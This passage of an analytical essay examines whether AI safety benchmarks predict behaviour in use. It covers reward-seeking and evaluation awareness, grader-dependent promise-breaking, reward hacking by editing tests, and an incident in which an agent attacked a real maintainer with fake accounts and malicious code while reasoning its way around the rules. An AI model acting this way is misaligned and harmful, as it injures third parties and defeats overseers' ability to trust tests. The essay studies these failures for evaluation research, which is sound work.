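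An observer can predict how an agent with a slightly wrong goal will behave if they know how closely that goal matched the intended one in familiar cases. A good test score doesn't show how close the match was, because the score measures Y and nobody observes Y′.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for the extreme case, in which exactly the same policies are best for the intended goal and for some other goal in every training situation. The paper's result about wrong goals, mentioned earlier, implies that a training procedure that doesn't favour one capable agent over another may then return an agent that misgeneralizes.

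Real training procedures are more likely to produce some solutions than others. If developers understood these biases well enough, they could predict which of two goals an agent would learn in an ambiguous environment. But the conflicting results on shape and colour in small mazes suggest that developers can't rely on such predictions yet.

The same paper examines an ambiguity that arises in almost any training with feedback. Suppose a model learns to predict whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer grades its answers without making any mistakes in training. The model might learn to answer whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would call it correct. Both kinds of model get full marks in training, but they differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer errs anywhere outside training, a training procedure that doesn't favour one capable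 model over another may produce the second kind. If the engineer also makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will be of the second kind.

The grader's verdict is therefore a proxy, like the background in Waterbirds, but it is much harder to remove. The background matches the bird in most of the training images, while the grader's verdict matches the intended one whenever the grading is correct. Developers can weaken other proxies by adding exceptions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in a few CoinRun levels. An exception to this proxy would be a task that the grader gets wrong, and on that task training rewards the proxy. If the developers correct the grader, its verdict matches the intended one again and the task is no longer an exception.

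A model may also be mistaken about what its grader rewards, and so lose reward in training. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training might correct only the model's belief about the grader and leave its tendency to follow the grader intact.

### Models that reason about their graders

There is evidence that language models learn to think about grading. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 reasoned more and more about how a task might be scored or monitored during a stage of capabilities training that preceded any safety training. The model did this even when nothing in the scenario mentioned scoring or monitoring. OpenAI calls this metagaming. It occurred in both alignment and capability tests, and in at least one environment it increased while the total length of the model's reasoning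 stayed about the same.

Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about a possible monitor without deciding whether it is being tested. Remarks by the model that its alignment was being tested appeared in 2% of alignment tests at first and in 20.6% later. No such remarks appeared in the capability tests, although metagaming increased there too. A developer who searched only for remarks about tests would therefore have missed much of the reasoning about grades.

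Reasoning about the grader, or metagaming, can also disappear without the developer knowing why. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of capability training to 2.7% in the released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or it may have learned not to mention the grader, and the company is still working on a way to tell the two apart.

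### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research tried to measure reward-seeking without relying on what a model writes in its reasoning. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They change that belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tune the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as if some fact about the grader were true. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI model acting on it, so the model can't just copy the behaviour. Telling the model directly what the grader wants would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see.

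Changing only the model's belief about the grader would leave its goal ambiguous. Python programmers can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an ordinary loop. If a model starts using comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. After reading that European law required comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must support the law and used them.

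The researchers therefore set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learns that the grader, G, prefers some feature f and that the other authority, D, prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where R is the share of outputs with feature f. If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap means that the model sides with the other authority.

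To combine results from different tasks, they replace each rate R with its log-odds, log[R/(1 − R)]. A feature that already appears in 90% of outputs can rise by at most 10 percentage points, so measuring the change in percentage points would understate the effect. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, as does a rise from 50% to about 92%, so the two count equally in log-odds.

### How the gap grew in training

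Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from o3's capability training. They used three coding-style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination.

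The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other authorities. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little, which suggests that the model hadn't simply become more obedient to authorities in general. The researchers also considered whether later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither would explain the rise.

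Two of the four main sets of tasks showed a clear increase, and the other two gave mixed results. All the checkpoints also came from a single training run, so it isn't clear how general the trend is.

The next experiment tested honesty. In a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could then finish the task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

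| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint chose what the grader favoured in both cases, including the one where the grader favoured honesty. The same model might therefore do very well or very badly on an ordinary honesty test, depending on what it inferred the test rewarded. The pattern was similar in the scenario about falsifying logs. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

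### Checking the measurement on models with a known disposition

A large gap is evidence of reward-seeking only if the method works on models whose dispositions the researchers already know. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. On short Python tasks, each version favoured the authority it was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in favour of the grader over the user.

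On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the measurement, because the original model already leaned towards the grader and the training had moved it towards users without fully reversing its lean. That may be right, but a developer who didn't know the model's history would have read the result as a sign of reward-seeking. Changes between two versions of a model seem more reliable as evidence than how far a single version leans.

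They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The training raised gpt-oss-120b's average gap for comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points, but raised Kimi K2.5's only from 2 to 15. This agrees with Redwood's separate impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to cheating more strongly. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the training had apparently made the models more responsive to graders in general.

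Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model has the intended goal and a 20% chance that it seeks reward. An ordinary test that both kinds of model would pass leaves these chances unchanged. If the belief test gives a small gap for 90% of models with the intended goal and 10% of reward-seekers, a small gap raises the chance of the intended goal to about 97%. These error rates are invented, and five models of known disposition are far too few to estimate the real ones.

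### When training chooses between ready-made policies

A model could also pass its tests because training has selected a policy that behaves well only in tests. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a small example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put one of two labels, A or B, in front of each easy multiple-choice science question. The questions under the two labels were identical.

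They first trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to imitate two characters. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name, so the researchers could see which policy was active. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time, and its accuracy was 0.40 under both labels.

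The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell to 0 under label B. When they trained on label B instead, the model came to answer as Bob and refused every question under label A.

This can't be an ordinary failure of capability, because the questions were the same under both labels. The original Gemma model scored about 65% on them, so the second round of training mostly restored that ability and tied it to one label.

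A simple calculation shows why the other label has no influence on the outcome. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed policies with weights w_i, and that training adjusts a score η_i for each policy, where w_i is proportional to the exponential of η_i. Let r_i be policy i's average reward on the training tasks. Gradient ascent on the average reward then changes the scores at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄), where r̄ = Σ w_j r_j

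Policies with above-average reward gain weight as the others lose it, and Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy with less than the maximum reward shrinks to zero. The rewards r_i come only from training tasks, so doing badly on other tasks does not reduce a policy's weight.

In a larger version, the researchers used six labels and 20 policies, each answering under three labels and refusing under the other three. After training on labels A, D and F, the model had about 60% accuracy under those three and 0% under the rest. In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions marked 2025 and then 2026 improved the answers for each year in turn, but the model kept refusing every question marked 2027. A developer who regularly retrained such a model on recent tasks would fix each known failure but still have a model that fails on next year's tasks.

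Barzdukas and colleagues caution that they planted the policies themselves, that the models were small, and that the labels and names were far more obvious than anything in ordinary training. The results were broadly the same with larger models, with different subjects in place of labels, and with different reasoning languages in place of names, but combining these changes proved difficult. The experiments show that a model can succeed in training and still behave badly elsewhere in this way. It is still unclear how often this happens in models that nobody has prepared for it.

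### A limit on what tests can prove

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states a general theorem about agents that respond to signs of a test. It has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees the agent's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- Agents can base their behaviour on a signal, z, that is correlated with being in a test.
- There are two possible agents with different dispositions that behave identically in all the tested situations and differently in some others.

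If two agents choose every action with the same probability in every tested situation, then every possible set of test results is equally likely for both. No test limited to those situations can tell the agents apart, and collecting more results of the same kind doesn't help.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already supplies two agents that the tests can't distinguish. It doesn't really depend on awareness of tests, since it applies equally to two agents that ignore the test and differ only in situations that nobody has tried. The signal adds a reason to expect the third assumption to hold even when the test tasks closely resemble real ones, because an agent can use a small cue to tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional limit and still regards tests as useful for finding failures and measuring behaviour within their range.

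In one simulation, two agents had nearly the same failure rate in tests but very different ones in another setting. Both had to cross a grid with deadly lava. One avoided lava everywhere, while the other took risky shortcuts when it saw few guardrails. Guardrails were always visible in the tests, where the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In a setting where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

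A second result by Santos-Grueiro limits how different an agent's behaviour can be in tests and in use. The probability of any given behaviour can differ between the two settings by at most √(2I), where I is the mutual information, in natural units, between what the agent observes and which setting it is in, with the two settings equally likely. If the agent's observations let it guess the setting correctly 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the difference can't exceed about 10 percentage points. If it can guess correctly 90% of the time, the limit is much weaker, at about 86 points.

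This gives developers a reason to make tests look like real use. But I covers everything the agent observes, including the task itself, so the agent can tell a test from real work just because the test is shorter or tidier. Even a limit of 10 points would allow a rare and very harmful action that never occurs in tests.

Removing obvious cues can still disrupt a crude trigger. Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to output one label when its instructions mentioned an evaluation and another when they mentioned deployment. It was right every time with the original wording, but only 15.9% of the time when the instructions were reworded. With the reworded instructions, it produced the "evaluation" label about as often for deployment as for evaluation. The model had evidently learned particular phrases. Rewording would be much less effective against a model that understood what an evaluation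 is.

### Evidence that a fixed set of tests leaves out

The theorem concerns an unchanged agent in a fixed set of tests, so one reply is to change something about the agent, as the experiments with opposite beliefs do. A model that follows its developers' wishes and one that follows its grader behave the same as long as both believe that the grader rewards what the developers want. Once the documents have taught them that it rewards something else, the models should behave differently, even on a familiar task.

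This takes the argument outside the theorem's scope, but it works only if fine-tuning on the documents changed the model's belief without changing its goal. Otherwise, the fine-tuned model's behaviour wouldn't support a conclusion about the original model. Højmark and colleagues think this condition probably holds, because the method gave mostly sensible results on models whose dispositions were already known. They acknowledge that they didn't broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks.

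The method also needed a lot of adjustment to work, and the models often failed to recall the planted facts in more complex tasks. If a developer tested a new model this way and found no gap, the model might not be seeking reward, or it might not have absorbed the documents. A more capable model could notice that someone had altered its beliefs and hide its preferences. The method compares only the authorities the researchers chose, so it would miss a model that followed something else, such as OpenAI's written rules for its models.

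Another reply is to look inside the model. Højmark and colleagues cite findings by Anthropic about two of its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that reads the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of grader awareness when neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned a grader. In Claude Fable 5, researchers found different internal patterns for training environments that were easier or harder to exploit. Suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. This last result is the strongest of the three because it shows that the representation affects what the model does, whereas the other two could reflect information that has no effect on its behaviour.

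Internal evidence would also fall outside the impossibility result about graders, which covers only training that depends on behaviour alone. But someone still has to show that an internal pattern corresponds to a goal and not to a habit limited to certain situations, which Santos-Grueiro regards as an unsolved problem. OpenAI also warns that training a model against its written reasoning, or against detectors that read its internal activity, may teach it to avoid detection. A developer who wants to keep a detector as evidence therefore has good reason not to train against it.

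## What evidence would validate a benchmark

The most direct way to check whether a test predicts misbehaviour in use is to forecast from it how often a model will misbehave, then release the model and count how often it does. OpenAI came closest to this in June 2026 with a method called deployment simulation. The company replays real conversations with an unreleased model, forecasts how often the model will misbehave, and compares the forecast with the model's behaviour after release.

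### Forecasts checked against real use

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep everything that came before each message and delete what came after.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
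4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the grader (a language model that labels each reply), and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Eleven of the 20 tracked categories concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violence or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts, lying about tool results or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

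OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and realised rates for 60 pairs from three releases in the GPT-5 series. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that roughly ranks them by frequency will correlate well with the outcome. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88. Using the rates of GPT-5.4's predecessor, GPT-5.2, as the forecast would have given about 0.87.

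One of the hypotheses Williams and colleagues registered in advance was that the simulation would predict more accurately than the assumption that nothing would change. That hypothesis failed. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

The simulation did better on large changes, which matter most to a developer. It predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a harmful-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test sets of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave got 7 of 13, which is about chance. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so the test sets could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 and the test sets got 7 of 10. Developers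 don't know before a release which rates will change a lot, so they can't tell when to trust the simulation over last year's figures.

Like constructed benchmarks, the difficult prompts were chosen because models fail on them. Their weak record as predictors is some evidence against using such a test to predict even the direction of a change, although these failures involve harmful content rather than misleading features.

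The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. This behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, and a search of simulated replies would have found it before that release. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns. The simulation forecast a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate rose to 35.2.

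To trace such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' messages again. Because the model and prompts were the same, any difference from the real rates came from the simulated environment or chance. They then compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the GPT-5.2 period to isolate the effect of the change in prompts. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the software generating the simulated replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

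A selection diagram marks a change in prompts as a difference in the mix of cases, and a change in environment as a difference in how the outcome is produced. Reweighting can correct for the prompts but not for the environment. Here the environment did more damage, even though one company ran both systems with the same model. The conditions of a constructed benchmark differ from an agent's working conditions far more than these two systems differed from each other.

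### Replaying conversations and replaying agents

Real conversations give a model few signs that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether finished transcripts came from evaluations. It classified 5.38% of real conversations as evaluations, along with 5.12% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests. Metagaming, or reasoning about graders and oversight, occurred in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of simulated ones, but in 76% of runs on reward-hacking tests.

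Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore started with about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with the coding agent Codex, and used a language model to simulate the tools' responses. They then asked another model to tell the real continuation of each session from a simulated one.

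At first, the simulated sessions fooled the judge trying to tell them from real ones only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in this environment, it also misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. For the next model, GPT-5.5, the paper gives forecasts for agentic work but no observed rates to compare them with. The evidence for agents so far therefore shows that the simulation is realistic, but not that its forecasts are accurate.

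Accuracy falls as the replayed conversations get further from current use. Researchers outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the predicted direction of change was right 63.9% of the time.

This evidence validates replayed traffic, not constructed benchmarks. The replayed messages come from the population the forecast is about, whereas Waterbirds and CoinRun use cases chosen to expose a failure. The grader also labels single replies, which rarely show what goal a model is pursuing. Benchmark makers could still use the same procedure of committing to a forecast, counting what they forecast after release, and publishing the misses.

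### An incident replayed with the facts changed

Forecasts deal with common misbehaviour. For rare and serious conduct, researchers can start from an incident and look for its cause.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could retrieve a protected piece of data from a practice network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with several models, including 10 in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake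 accounts to push malware on real developers* that an error in the instructions had put the intended route off limits, making the task very difficult or impossible within the rules.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", so perhaps it attacked them only because it believed they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, from no additions to 16.

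With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet it kept attacking in every trial, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

If a false belief about the maintainer fully explained the attacks, these corrections should have stopped them. But as in the experiments that gave models opposite beliefs about their grader, the researchers controlled only what the model read, not what it concluded. Mythos 5 sometimes still argued that the maintainer was simulated. Its most common bad argument relied on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 bad arguments, and all of them supported the conclusion that allowed the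 attack to continue, whereas ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task, though they consider that hard to establish.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, there is a good case that this conduct shows a wrong goal. Mythos 5 was competent, and "get the data" fits its behaviour better than "get the data within the rules". It also tried different means to one end, which no model did in the goblin case. AISI later ran 100 simulated scenarios of the same type, and when Mythos 5 held back in these, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or scope. But the explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 trials, and an agent that wanted the data regardless of the rules would have ignored it. A goal such as "finish the task unless someone has plainly forbidden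 the method" fits most of these results.

The incident is much weaker evidence about where such a goal comes from. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, but they lacked detailed information about the training. If they are right, the reward itself may have been flawed, which would make the incident a case of specification gaming, unlike the failure in CoinRun.

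### Whether the method would notice

In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six models did so in 8% or fewer. Mythos 5 had also been the main offender in July, so the ranking agrees with events as far as the two can be compared. But AISI wrote the scenarios after the incident, so they reconstruct it rather than predict it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes applying the test to Astra before the model's release. Those results could become a proper check on the benchmark if someone later counts how often Astra attempts such attacks in use.

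Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, with rates between 0% and 1%. They also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Astra poses a different problem, because it concluded in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. OpenAI's tool simulation was nearly undetectable to GPT-5.4, the only model it had to fool, but a more capable model might detect it.

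Counting how often models notice a test doesn't show how much noticing it changes their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but said little about how the model would otherwise have behaved. Researchers could estimate this by varying the signs that a task is a test while keeping the task the same, much as AISI varied the facts about the maintainer.

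Searching records of past runs can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the fourth because it overlooked a set of runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as serious.

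There were four incidents in 481 million transcripts. The rate was some 2,500 times as high, about 2 in 100,000, in the first search, which covered only security tests where the model might have reached the internet. All four incidents happened in one supplier's tests, where Claude was told it had no internet access but a misconfiguration had given it some. To know the risk, a developer needs the rate under such conditions and an estimate of how often they arise.

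Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is very unlikely to be severe, pervasive misalignment that the company's tests have missed, but acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. If it is, a clean result may mean only that the tests missed a problem.

Laboratories address this kind of doubt with positive controls, which are samples known to contain whatever the test looks for. To do the same for wrong goals, one team could train some agents to pursue a known proxy, mix them with ordinary agents and give them to evaluators who don't know which are which. Suppose the evaluators find 7 of 10 planted goals and raise no false alarms. If an agent had a 10% chance of having a wrong goal before the test, a clean result would lower that chance to about 3%. Planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so the remaining chance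 could well be higher.

### The missing study

No published study seems to have scored many training methods on a constructed benchmark and then measured how often the resulting agents pursue the wrong goal in use. Such a study would start with one language model that has already been through most of a deployed agent's training. Researchers would apply perhaps 20 methods to copies of it, repeating each method several times to measure the effect of chance. They would run every copy on the benchmark and then on real tasks with restricted permissions, including tasks where the proxy and the intended goal conflict.

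Comparing existing models from different companies would take less work, but the results would be harder to interpret. More capable models might score higher on the benchmark and behave better in use even if no training method affected either. Using a single starting model removes much of this problem, but the results then apply only to that model and the last stages of its training.

The forecasts must be public before anyone sees the outcomes. Williams and colleagues tried to do this, but revisions complicated their result. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. Later they found errors in their figures, including the forecasts from difficult prompts. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over those prompts was 0.13 with the March forecasts,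 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. They caution against treating the last figure as confirmatory.

The main evidence would be rank agreement, or how closely the benchmark's ranking of methods matches their ranking in real use. A standard measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for unrelated rankings. For example, 20 methods form 190 pairs. If the two rankings agree on 152 pairs and disagree on 38, τ is (152 − 38)/190 = 0.6.

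The study needs enough methods to estimate the correlation precisely. An ordinary correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.8 with 20 methods, but from −0.6 to 0.97 with five, which would make the study nearly worthless. The study should also report how well simple alternatives predict the outcome, such as a general capability score or the assumption that every method works equally well. The 0.91 in OpenAI's study would have looked impressive without the no-change comparison.

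A developer could then judge whether an agent is similar enough to those in the study by using Bell and colleagues' benchmark-matching method or by comparing mechanisms.

### Tests for a stand-in

A benchmark score stands in for behaviour in use in the same way that cholesterol stands in for heart disease in a drug trial. Medical statisticians have argued for decades about when such surrogate endpoints are trustworthy. Ross Prentice proposed the best-known criteria in 1989. Let x be the treatment, s the surrogate and t the true outcome:

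1. x affects s.
2. x affects t.
3. s and t are associated.
4. For anyone who knows s, x adds no information about t: P(t | s, x) = P(t | s).

For a benchmark, x is the training method, s is the score, and t is whether the agent pursues the intended goal in use. The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet, because it fails whenever a method affects the agent's goal by a route the benchmark doesn't measure. In the invented example of methods A and B, agents that relied only weakly on the proxy succeeded 95% of the time after method A and 85% after method B. The method still affected success among agents with the same reliance, so a measure of reliance would not meet the criterion.

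A surrogate can be strongly associated with the outcome and still mislead. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and some drugs suppress those beats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo. Penalising a model for suspicious written reasoning carries a similar risk.

Prentice's fourth criterion is difficult to confirm, because a study may simply be too small to detect the remaining effect of x. Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proposed in 2000 that researchers combine many trials instead. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a_i, and on the true outcome, b_i, and fit a line:

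b_i = c + d × a_i + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in b_i that the line explains. If it is close to 1, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the outcome well. This R² is separate from the association among individual patients, which was misleading with the heart drugs.

In the missing study, each trial would compare one method with ordinary training. Suppose the fitted line is b = −1 + 0.5a, where a is the gain on the benchmark and b is the gain in deployment, both in percentage points, and nearly all results fall within 4 points of it. A method that gains 20 points on the benchmark should gain between 5 and 13 points in deployment. One that gains 6 points could do anything from losing 2 to gaining 6. Only benchmark gains above 10 points would support a claim of improvement in deployment, so most differences between good methods would be too small to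 support one.

OpenAI reports both kinds of evidence. The correlation of 0.91 compares levels of misbehaviour. OpenAI also reports that the direction of change from one model to the next was correct in 12 of 13 cases, which is closer to what the trial-level approach requires.

Even a high trial-level R² applies only to treatments like those in the trials. A surrogate that works for one class of drugs can fail for another that acts differently on the body. Similarly, a benchmark validated on methods that reweight rare examples would need new evidence before anyone used it to judge regret-based training or a new kind of safety training.

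### How many trials a rate needs

Estimating a rare failure rate takes a lot of trials. If an agent fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent has no failures in 100,000 trials, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.003%. Agents that carry out a million tasks a day could still fail about 30 times a day at that rate. To show with the same confidence that a failure occurs less than once in 10 million tasks, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

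The formula assumes evaluators recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.006%. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues more cautiously assumed that their search would find a kind only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. On those assumptions, about 700,000 conversations were enough to detect kinds with rates above 0.00286%, almost the same limit that 100,000 perfectly checked trials would give.

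Repeated runs of one scenario aren't fully independent either. In AISI's simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 delivered no malicious code in three runs of each of 100 scenarios. Treating the 300 runs as independent gives an upper limit of 1% on the rate of malicious code. If the three runs of a scenario always had the same outcome, there would be only 100 independent observations and the limit would be 3%. Both limits apply only to scenarios like AISI's, and because the model may have recognised the test, they can't be extended to work it takes to be real.

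More trials under the same conditions can't show how an agent behaves under different ones. A hundred thousand runs on a correctly configured network would not have shown what Claude does when a misconfiguration connects it to the internet. Williams and colleagues suggest that developers can use their trials more efficiently by concentrating on risky situations and then correcting for how rare those are. Suppose a proxy and the intended goal conflict in 0.1% of an agent's tasks. If 10,000 trials of such tasks produce no failures, the upper limit on their failure rate is 0.03%, and they contribute at most 0.00003% to the overall failure rate. Constructed benchmarks are well suited to supplying such tasks if someone has identified the proxy and measured how often the conflict arises in use.

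Comparing two methods also requires many trials. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% failure rate from a 1% rate at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 2,300 tasks per method. If the rates are 20 and 10 per 100,000, they need about 235,000 tasks per method. The missing study is therefore practical for failures that occur in a few per cent of cases where the proxy and the goal conflict, but hardly practical for the rarest failures.

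### Evidence for each claim

The five claims that a benchmark might support need very different amounts of evidence:

| Claim about agents | Evidence that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The failure can occur | One agent that competently pursues the proxy, with a check that it could do the intended task | Repeated failure to produce it in suitable agents, though this suggests only that it is rare |
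| It occurs by a certain mechanism | Experiments that change only the supposed cause, both on the benchmark and in an agent with similar training to deployed ones | Removing the supposed cause leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged |
| One method prevents it better than another | Many methods compared on the benchmark and in use, with public forecasts made beforehand and a high trial-level R² | Gains on the benchmark do not predict gains in use |
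| It will occur at a certain rate in use | A representative sample of real tasks, enough trials for the rate in question, a grader with a known miss rate, and a count after release | Realised rates fall outside the forecast range, or the previous model's rates predict them just as well |
| This agent has the intended goal | Tests of this agent in situations where the plausible goals lead to different behaviour, using methods that have found planted goals in similar agents | The agent competently pursues another goal in any of these situations |
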